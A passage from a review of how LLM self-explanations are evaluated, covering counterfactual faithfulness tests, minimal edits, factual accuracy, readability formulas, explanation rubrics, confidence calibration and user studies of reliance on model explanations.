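Contrastivity requires an explanation to show why the model gave this answer and not another, which makes a stock explanation easier to catch. Nauta and colleagues base the property on Miller, who argued in 2019 that people want an event explained "relative to some other event that did not occur". The contrast determines which of many causes the explanation should mention. A doctor who asks why the model suspects heart disease rather than a strained muscle wants to hear that the patient has pain when he climbs stairs. If she asks why the model suspects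 heart disease in him and not in his 38-year-old brother, who has the same pain, the relevant fact is the patient's age.

One way to get a contrastive explanation is to ask the model to change the input until it would give the other answer. This self-generated counterfactual explanation is unusually easy to check. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives an example. Given a résumé, Llama 2 70B answered that the candidate was not a good fit for a senior software job. Asked for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer to yes, it replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. In a new session, the researchers showed the model only the edited résumé and asked the original question. It answered yes, so the explanation passed the check.

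The test requires a new session, since in the old one the model might output "yes" only because the user had just asked for an edit that would produce that answer. Even in a new session, a pass shows only that the model's outputs agree with one another, which is Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to faithfulness tests in general.

Madsen and colleagues ran the check on film reviews, two sets of reading questions and a task that involved judging whether one text follows from another. Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on the film reviews, and Falcon did poorly throughout. The researchers also asked each model to list the words it needed for its answer, then hid those words and checked whether it could still answer. With this format, Llama 2 70B did well on two of the other tasks and badly on the film reviews. Good results with one format or task are therefore weak evidence of how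 a model will do with another.

Newer and larger models succeed much more often at editing a text so that their own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. On film reviews, the smallest Llama's edits changed its answer 4% of the time, and the largest Llama's did so 89% of the time. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

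Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model first list the words behind its answer and then edit only those. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important. They conclude that this prompt makes explanations look better but lowers their faithfulness. Their figures are more mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, the edits changed the answer more often in 11 of 20 comparisons, but less often for all three of the largest Qwen models. Edits that look more human are therefore not necessarily more faithful.

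### Edits that work and edits that are minimal

A model could pass Madsen and colleagues' check by replacing the whole résumé with an ideal candidate's. The new résumé would get a yes, but the applicant wouldn't learn what was wrong with the old one. A useful edit must therefore also be minimal, so that no smaller change would have been enough.

Minimality is hard to measure in ordinary text, because nobody can try every possible résumé. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses small tables instead. Its heart-disease task describes each patient by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, with a limited list of values for each, which gives 1,936 possible patients. The researchers asked each model about all of them, so for any patient they knew the nearest one with the opposite answer.

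The study measured the distance between two patients as the average of their differences in age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, each divided by its range. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a man of 60 with a blood pressure of 140 and a cholesterol of 240, and the nearest patient who would get a different answer is the same man at 50. Ages run from 30 to 80, so the distance is (10/50)/4, or 0.05. If the model instead describes a woman of 30 with the lowest listed blood pressure and cholesterol, 110 and 150, the distance is (30/50 + 1 + 30/70 + 90/150)/4, or 0.66. She would also get a different answer, but she is 0.61 farther away than the nearest such patient.

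The table shows the results for heart disease, first when the models could edit freely and then when the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work.

| Model | Free edits that change the answer | Average overshoot of those edits | "Smallest" edits that change the answer | "Smallest" edits that really are the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.19 | 32% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.30 | 25% | 11% |
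| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94% | 0.41 | 34% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 91% | 0.30 | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.47 | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.34 | 19% | 10% |
| o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 18% |

Unless asked for the smallest edit, the models made edits so large that they were almost certain to change the prediction. In about a third of cases, o3 chose the most extreme patient in the table. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually made one too small to change the prediction. This is the worse failure because it makes the explanation false. A patient might be told that the model would call him healthy if his blood pressure were 130, when it would not.

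Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple causes of these failures. The models could mostly compare distances, and o3 picked the nearest of four examples every time. The answers were also stable enough to predict. When the researchers reworded Llama's income-prediction task in 50 ways, 91% of its failed edits failed in every version. The most likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. None of 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B on a similar task about house prices contained reasoning about how it would answer the edited question, and the traces often described the decision as if another model were making it. Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

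These models are now old, and the larger models that Kalyvas and colleagues tested often managed to change the answer even though the prompt asked for minimal edits. But replacing "dull" with "engaging" takes a film review well past the point where the answer changes, and nobody knows what the smallest sufficient edit would have been. With a number such as blood pressure, a model can much more easily make an edit that is too small. Self-explanations can still be useful when a model's edits are poor, since the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues found that ordinary explanations help observers predict a model's answers about similar patients.

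A developer who needs reliable counterfactuals can use a program that tries many edits and keeps those that change the answer. Teofili and colleagues found such searches more trustworthy than the models' own explanations, but far more expensive, because every trial requires another query. They therefore used the model's explanations to choose which fields to change, and searched only those. This cut the cost by up to a factor of ten, with explanations of comparable quality.

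### True of the world or true of the model?

The explanation for the man with chest pain claims that pain on effort is typical of narrowed arteries and that this pain led the model to answer "likely". A doctor can check only the first claim in a textbook. *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement* (2024) defines factual accuracy as the correctness of the individual claims in an explanation, meaning claims of the first kind. Madsen and colleagues point out that such fact-checking works only for explanations about facts, not for a model's opinions.

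To measure factual accuracy, an evaluator splits the explanation into claims and has experts check each one. A model judge can do part of this work if it has a reference to compare with. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, the references were rationales written by experts. About 85% of the reasoning the judge accepted was correct according to experts, and it accepted about 84% of the reasoning they considered correct. One of its errors was to give credit for a tentative idea that the model being evaluated later rejected.

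Measured error rates vary widely. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians rated GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations of whether an image of a heart recording showed a heart attack. They rated 58% of GPT-4o's 40 explanations completely incorrect and 5% fully correct. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37 explanations, they rated 54% completely incorrect and 32% fully correct. The samples are small, the models are no longer current, and the task requires reading fine details from an image.

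At the other extreme, *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports errors in 7% of the feedback that a model gave on statistics exams. By the paper's figures, the error rate was about 3% for feedback on correct answers and 11% for feedback on incorrect answers, where students most need a sound explanation. In one task, the model displayed the formula from the official solution while explaining a different method.

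Part of the variation comes from what evaluators count as an error. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), experts on the environmental impact of products found incorrect or misleading information in 37% of responses, with rates from 25% to 63% depending on the model. A single error was enough for a response to be counted, and reviewers could mark down an accurate answer because of its explanation. This rule penalizes longer responses because they have more chances to include an error. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, a response with 20 independent claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

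The choice of model matters at least as much. *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability* reports factual inaccuracies in 18 of the Chinese model Wenxin Yiyan's 20 answers to patients' questions about high blood pressure in pregnancy, and in none of GPT-5's 20. These were general medical answers rather than explanations of a decision, so the results measure a model's accuracy on the subject without testing how accurately it describes its own reasons.

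A false claim in an explanation can still be the model's real reason for its answer. If an explanation cites an abnormality that is not in the heart recording, the model may have misread the image, or it may have added the abnormality to the explanation after reaching its diagnosis. The developer has to find out which happened, because better image reading would correct the diagnosis only in the first case.

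## Is the explanation clear, and does clarity help?

An explanation can be faithful and true and still confuse its readers. Evaluators use "clarity" to mean three different things. Some measure features of the text, such as its length or readability score, some ask readers how clear they found it, and some test whether readers can answer questions correctly afterwards. These measures can disagree, because a short text may be hard to understand and a reader may feel well informed but be wrong.

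### What readability formulas measure

The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The sentence "Heart disease is likely because the pain comes on with effort, which is typical of narrowed arteries" has 17 words and 26 syllables, so it scores 9.1, a ninth-grade reading level. Splitting it into two sentences after "effort" lowers the score to 5.8. Reversing the word order leaves the score at 9.1, although nobody could then understand the sentence.

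*The Biased Oracle* (2025) applied this formula and four others to medical explanations by language models and found that the explanations tended to exceed the reading level recommended for the public. Such results depend partly on which formula is used. In *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025), people and two models, Mistral and Qwen, simplified biomedical texts. The human versions were the hardest to read by Flesch-Kincaid, at grade 12.7, compared with 11.8 for Mistral and 11.5 for Qwen. They were the easiest by the Dale-Chall formula, which uses a list of familiar words, at 9.4 compared with 12.3 for Mistral and 12.4 for Qwen.

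*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid, the most popular formula in research on such summaries, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings. Dale-Chall did best, at 0.37. The ranking of the formulas is uncertain with so few texts, but none of them matched the ratings closely.

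One of the summaries shows why. Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, while most formulas put it at college level or above. It used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that this is a very serious lung disease, which helps the reader without shortening the long words.

### Ratings and comprehension tests

Readers notice such definitions, so their ratings can capture more than a formula does. But a poorly designed question limits what a rating can show. On the comprehensibility scale in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), only explanations with "No complexity" get the top score, so an accurate account of a complicated decision may never get it. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) asks for a single rating of whether an explanation is sensible, is clear and captures the rationale, so a low score could mean a failure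 on any of the three.

Ratings also measure how well readers *feel* they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts and images that explain a model's output, such as heat maps. Adding a language model's written explanation raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. These ratings don't show whether the text helped people read the charts correctly or only made the charts seem easier.

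Ratings are more informative when raters have something definite to identify. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who did not know the intended level identified it for about 50% of the explanations, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They judged most of the explanations to suit high school. When the researchers instead picked explanations from websites for each level, raters identified the intended level for 79% of them. That comparison covers only 40 questions, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the results show that an evaluator can't assume an explanation is simple just because the prompt asked for a simple one.

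In a comprehension test, evaluators ask readers a question that the explanation should enable them to answer, such as which fact led the model to answer "likely" for the man with chest pain. A cardiologist might guess "the chest pain" without reading anything, so this test needs a control group too. The test works better if the explanation gives an unexpected reason, such as his normal cholesterol, because few people would guess it.

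Comprehension tests have limits too. They cover only what the evaluator thought to ask. A reader may also struggle for a long time before answering correctly, so the evaluator should record the time taken as well. And readers can get full marks on a test about an explanation that is false.

An explanation can be hard to understand because of its concepts, even if its words and sentences are short. Reiter describes a professor of ecology who struggled with explanations from a system that classified leaves, because it relied on features he did not normally use. This is a failure of comprehensibility as Nejadgholi and colleagues define it, and readability formulas would not detect it.

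### The Rubrik's CUBE rubric

Evaluators can make ratings more precise by replacing one broad question with many narrow ones. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) do this in *Rubrik's Cube* with a rubric modelled on the ones teachers use to mark essays. They considered including "clarity" but dropped it because the definitions they found were too vague.

The rubric sorts explanations into three types. Each type includes the requirements of the one above it in the table.

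| Type | What it must contain | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | The choice made, and a reason for it | Language: grammaticality, word choice, cohesion. Content: conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
| Justification | Also evidence for the reason | Also plausible evidence |
| Argument | Also emotional appeals or qualifiers, such as "undeniably" | Also a clear stance |

Cohesion means that words such as "because" and "therefore" link the sentences, and coherence means that the ideas follow from one another. Together, the two roughly cover composition. Conciseness corresponds to compactness, and an explanation lacks it if it includes redundant or irrelevant sentences. Appropriateness means that the content suits the audience and the occasion.

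The evaluator first defines the task, the audience and the purpose, then answers a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, the sentence about the man's heart disease states a choice and a reason, so it is at least a commentary. If it passes all six tests of language and content, the evaluator looks for evidence. The general knowledge about arteries counts as evidence, so the explanation is a justification, and a good one if the evidence is plausible. If it fails any of the six tests, it is a bad commentary and the evaluation stops.

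The rubric does not cover confidence or translucence. It treats hedges such as "probably" as qualifiers, which are a mark of an argument, the type of explanation that aims to persuade. Honestly adding "probably" to an explanation could therefore change its classification from justification to argument.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues collected about 26,000 explanations from seven people and six models. These people and models chose the most likely continuation of a story, identified logical fallacies, answered reading questions and graded essays by English learners, and explained each answer. Two experts and GPT-4o then applied the rubric to 920 of the explanations, without considering whether the answers were correct.

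Most of the explanations were justifications, and few were bad. About 97% of the bad explanations by open models and 99% of those by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on conciseness, typically by repeating details from the question. The bad explanations by professional language assessors mostly failed on grammar, and those by the other human writers mostly failed on coherence.

A much smaller study, *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), found the same weakness. Six people rated explanations of whether ten rumours were true. They gave the model's explanations 3.76 out of 5 for conciseness, compared with 4.16 for those written by human experts. They rated the two almost equally for readability and soundness, but rated the model's as more persuasive (4.12 against 3.67).

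Galvan-Sosa and colleagues report agreement between the two experts of 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the individual questions, where 1 is perfect. The researchers designed their measure to give partial credit, so high scores are easier to reach. If one rater chooses "commentary" and the other "justification", they still score 0.67. Command R+, one of the models they tried as a rater, labelled 894 of the 920 explanations as justifications, yet its agreement with the experts on type was 0.83.

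The experts' totals show more disagreement. One classified 221 explanations as arguments and the other 422. Their totals for all the types imply that they disagreed about the type of at least 206 explanations, or 22%. The finding about conciseness is more reliable because the margin is so large, but claims about which tasks produce more arguments depend heavily on the rater.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

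A wordy explanation might be justified if the extra words helped readers judge the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

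In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5. The models' internal confidence, computed from the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

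Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The study probably exaggerates the overestimate, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence. The models therefore got only 50% to 55% of them right, and readers could not know that so many of the answers were doubtful.

The second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied the explanations. Long ones from GPT-3.5 had a median length of 115 words, and short ones 34. A third kind was only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]," with no reasons given.

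Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no reasons. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues call this a length bias. That term may be too specific, since the longer explanations also contained more reasons, which readers may have found convincing.

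The models are old, but that matters less here because the finding is about readers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may reinforce the problem, because developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones.

### When more explanation reduces acceptance

More explanation does not always make people more receptive. *Demystifying AI for the workforce* (Yang, Lu and Cooke, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,107 gig workers from a large food-delivery platform in China, where software assigns orders and rates performance. The experiment compared factual explanations, which give the reasons for a decision, with counterfactual ones, which describe what would have led to a different decision. It also compared local explanations, about one worker's case, with global ones, about how the system works in general. The table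 gives an invented example of each combination.

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | You lost your bonus because three of your deliveries were late. | The system withholds bonuses for late deliveries. |
| Counterfactual | If one fewer of your deliveries had been late, you would have kept your bonus. | A rider with fewer late deliveries would keep the bonus. |

Workers accepted decisions more readily when the explanation was counterfactual rather than factual, and when it was local rather than global. But these benefits were smaller when the explanation was both local and counterfactual. A follow-up study with a simpler scenario confirmed the pattern. Yang and colleagues attribute the reduction to mental overload, because the worker has to take in the details of the case and imagine an alternative at the same time.

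How harmful the combination is depends on what it is compared with. Suppose acceptance is 3.0 on a five-point scale for a factual, global explanation, and either change alone raises it to 3.4. If the two benefits added up, the combination would score 3.8. A score of 3.5 would therefore count as a reduced benefit, even though it would be the highest of the four. Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026), an account of the research for the public, makes the stronger claim that acceptance drops.

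The illustration in *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, from the Journal of Management Studies, does not isolate the effect either. It involves a hypothetical rider named Alex. The bad explanation attributes a fall in his rating to his "latency in the downtown zone" and to an acceptance rate that "deviated from the optimal algorithm". The good one is advice to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. The bad version contains no counterfactual, but it is hard to follow because of its jargon, and plain words might make it clear without removing any information.

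Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of an explanation's quality. If the software penalized a rider by mistake, an explanation that made him accept the penalty would harm him. The experiment gives platforms a reason to keep explanations simple for people who read them in traffic, but it doesn't show that the simpler explanations left workers better informed.

### Saying how sure the model is

Evaluators can measure stated confidence in two ways. One is AUC. The other is calibration, which is whether confidence matches accuracy. To calculate the expected calibration error, the evaluator groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

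ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 60% are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 45% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.20.

An explanation needs to do well on both calibration error and AUC. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its AUC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

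The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. For all three models, readers were least confident when the model wrote that it was "not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure" and most confident with "sure". Such wording can only improve readers' judgement if it matches the model's real chance of being right.

In the experiment, each question appeared with all three wordings, regardless of the model's internal confidence. The researchers then selected the estimates from cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, such as "not sure" with low internal confidence. In these cases, readers' calibration and AUC were both better than with the ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that honest wording helps, though it is a simulation, because nobody in the study saw only matched explanations. People who did might learn to rely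 on the wording more.

Judging confidence better did not lead participants to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. Even when the wording correctly signaled a likely mistake, most lacked the knowledge to find the right answer. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result for numerical confidence scores, which made users' trust better calibrated but did not make their decisions more accurate. A warning may be more useful to someone who can look the answer up or consult a colleague.

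Instructing a model to sound more or less sure can also introduce errors into its explanation. Steyvers and colleagues told the model to mention that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. When asked about a moving cart that hits another and sticks to it, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that they might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. When told to sound sure and be brief, it wrote that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is also false (momentum is). An evaluator who changes the tone of an explanation should therefore check its facts again.

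### Saying where the explanation stops holding

Translucence is different from confidence in the answer. A model may assign a 95% probability to the man having heart disease but be poor at identifying which facts led to that answer. Steyvers and colleagues varied only how confident the model sounded in its answer, so their results do not show how readers respond to a warning that the *explanation* may be incomplete.

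Reiter gives examples of limits that an explanation should state. A model of lung-cancer risk trained only on data from Americans may be inaccurate for a woman in Delhi who has breathed heavily polluted air and been malnourished most of her life. It may also be less reliable for an adopted man who doesn't know his family history, though it still produces a risk estimate.

The simplest measure of translucence is whether the text mentions a limit. But a model could pass by ending every explanation with "I may be wrong", from which the reader learns nothing about the particular case. An evaluator should therefore test both cases where a limit applies and cases where it does not. For the lung-cancer model, the warning about training data should appear for the woman in Delhi but not for a typical American patient.

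The evaluator can then ask readers how much they would rely on the explanation in each case, and compare their answers with those of readers who saw the same text without the warning. A useful warning lowers reliance for the woman in Delhi and leaves it unchanged for the American. If it lowers both equally, readers have become more cautious but have not learned where the explanation fails.

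## Does the explanation help people decide?

An explanation can be clear and honest about its limits without improving people's decisions. To find out whether it does, researchers either ask people how much they trust the system and how useful they found the explanation, or give them a task and count their right and wrong decisions. These two measures often give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which concerns fact-checking, distinguishes them as subjective and behavioural reliance.

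### Appropriate reliance in numbers

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients and gets 70 right. Doctors who see only its answers accept 56 of the 70 right ones (80%) and 15 of the 30 wrong ones (50%). Because the question is yes or no, a doctor who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, so these doctors get 56 + 15 = 71 patients right. Another group of doctors also reads an explanation of each answer. They accept 63 of the right answers (90%) and 21 of the wrong ones (70%), and get 63 + 9 = 72 right. In general,

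accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)

where *p* is the share of the model's answers that are right, *a* is the share of right answers that people accept, and *w* is the share of wrong answers that they accept.

The explanations slightly improved the doctors' accuracy. But overreliance (*w*) rose from 50% to 70%, and the gap between *a* and *w* shrank from 30 points to 20, so the doctors became worse at telling good advice from bad. Reporting only accuracy would hide this. Another useful comparison is with someone who accepts all the advice. Here that person would get 70 patients right, nearly as many as the doctors who read 100 explanations.

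In real studies, when a question has more than two possible answers, people who reject a model's wrong answer still have to find the right one. Agreement with the model also overstates reliance on it unless people commit to an answer before seeing the model's, because they may have reached the same answer themselves.

### What trust ratings miss

The simplest trust scale is a single statement such as "I trust this assistant". *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu et al., 2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were news reporters and that AI assistants were suggesting headlines. Some suggestions came with an ordinary explanation, some with no explanation, and some with a false explanation that the researchers had told the model to give. Participants rated whether each response made sense, whether it helped them decide on a headline, and whether they trusted the assistant. The ratings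 averaged close to 4 out of 5, and none of them differed significantly between suggestions with ordinary explanations, false explanations and no explanation.

When the same people compared several responses side by side, they ranked the false explanations lower. But users normally see one response at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to ordinary use. Those ratings may still hide small differences, since there is little room to show them when most answers score near the top of the scale. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary, "genuine" explanations reflected the model's reasoning, and did not test this.

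Trust can also fall without any change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interface that splits a model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and marks those the papers don't support. Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited model-written drafts, once with this interface and once with ordinary source citations. Afterwards they completed the Trust in Explainable AI scale, which averages their ratings of several statements from 1 to 7. Trust in the model was 4.22 with the citations and 3.68 with the new interface, a significant difference.

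To measure reliance, the researchers compared each finished text with the draft:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

An editor who replaces 50 words of a 200-word draft scores 0.75. The average did not change significantly, at 0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, possibly because participants had only about 20 minutes per task and had to learn a new interface. One weakness of the measure is that an editor who checks every claim and finds nothing wrong leaves the draft alone, and so gets the same score as one who checks nothing.

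Martin-Boyle and colleagues dropped the item "I am wary of the AI" from the trust scale, following earlier advice that the scale is more consistent without it. The omission is odd because wariness is much of what such an interface should produce.

### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues measured decisions directly, using physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged whether each of eight answers from the model was correct, without knowing that four were.

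One group of 25 saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why it might be correct and why it might not. The researchers compare the two-sided version to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths against its weaknesses.

Half the answers were right, so the share that participants judged correct is the average of *a* and *w*. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers, *w*, is therefore twice that share minus *a*. For reasoning traces, this is 2 × 64.5 − 75.0, or 54.0%. The table shows the same calculation for all five groups. The researchers use "false trust" to mean the share of wrong answers among those that participants judged correct.

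| What participants saw | Judged correct | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*w*) | Accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
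| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The paper prints slightly different accuracies in its main text. Those in the table are from its appendix and agree with the acceptance rates.)

The ranking depends on the measure. Participants accepted the most wrong answers with the one-sided explanation, but "false trust" was highest with no explanation, because that measure also depends on how many right answers people accept, and the group without explanations accepted the fewest right answers. Traces and two-sided explanations tied on accuracy, although people who saw traces accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

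### Do the figures support the conclusions?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures don't fit this well. Without an explanation, participants accepted right answers only 6 points more often than wrong ones. With any of the four kinds of explanation, the gap was between 15 and 21 points, and it was widest for traces. They also write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but by their own definition, false trust was lower in both groups.

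The two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Summaries also had both effects, by smaller margins, as did traces if a 0.2-point difference is counted. The researchers nonetheless describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that had both effects.

The significance tests support a narrower conclusion. They compare each group only with the two-sided group, so they do not show whether traces or one-sided explanations differ from answers alone. The two-sided group was significantly more accurate than the answer-only group (*p* = 0.032) and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (*p* = 0.017). It did not differ significantly from the trace or summary groups on any measure of judgement. Only two of the twelve tests were significant, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple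 tests.

The samples are also small. The two-sided group accepted 7.3 points fewer wrong answers than the answer-only group, a difference of about seven judgements. In a simple comparison, the two groups' accuracy also differed by 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

Length may explain some of the effect. The prompt allowed 250 words for a one-sided explanation and 250 words for each half of a two-sided one. The case against an answer can also be weak. For one integral that the model had solved correctly, the case against the answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or get a sign wrong, which gave no reason to think that the model had done so.

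Two-sided explanations are still the most promising of the five where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, and they are easy to produce. A different type might be better for a more reliable model. If 90% of the answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, their accuracy would be about 72% with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. People would probably accept more answers from a better model, but the calculation shows how much the results depend on half the study's answers being wrong.

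### Helpful explanations and familiar problems

Participants also reported whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They called the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases, the two-sided one in 72%, the summary in 64% and the trace in 57%. The one-sided explanation came from a different model, which had seen only the answer. People also accepted the most wrong answers when they were shown this explanation.

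Participants judged answers less accurately when they found a trace helpful. They judged 87% of those answers to be correct, and their accuracy was 56%. When they found the trace unhelpful, they judged only 36% to be correct, and their accuracy was 67%. A confusing trace may sometimes be a useful sign that the model went wrong. With two-sided explanations, however, accuracy was higher when participants found the text helpful (64% against 51%).

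Before seeing each answer, participants reported whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows how accurately they then judged the model's answer.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
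| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation and worst with the two-sided one. Their "false trust" was about the same in both groups, so the extra mistakes were mostly rejections of right answers. The arguments against the answer may have led them to reject something they knew. But these figures could come from as few as 13 judgements, so the difference may just be chance.

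The two-sided explanation did best when people thought they might solve the problem with more time. Palod and colleagues claim the same advantage for people who could not solve the problem at all, but that group had higher accuracy and lower "false trust" with traces than with the two-sided explanation (43.9% against 45.9% for false trust). With the answer alone, both of these less confident groups were right slightly less than half the time.

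### More reliance, no more accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a less favourable result. The 320 participants made 20 predictions each. Half of them predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether a school student would pass a class. Everyone saw a short list of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else. The others also saw a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, or one that the model had been told to write using propaganda and logical fallacies. An explanation in this last style describes a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

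Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but reliance did. Participants followed the model's predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than without one. Persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, and reliance was lower still with propaganda-style explanations, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.

Relying more on a model that is usually right should raise accuracy a little, even if people can't tell when it is wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time and people accept 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain that small. But in an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more.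 This happened even though participants had a good chance to notice the model's mistakes, because they learned after every prediction whether they had been right.

The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate and more reliant on the model, but neither expectation held. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the model when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when they saw one of the two persuasive styles. That difference was not significant either. The main risk in this experiment therefore came from ordinary explanations rather than deliberate manipulation.

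### A large gain on law-school questions

An explanation can also improve decisions substantially. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, split 80 people into four groups of 20 and gave each person ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The model, ChatGPT-5, was right on six and wrong on four. In the table, "errors recovered" is the share of questions the model got wrong that participants answered correctly.

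| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

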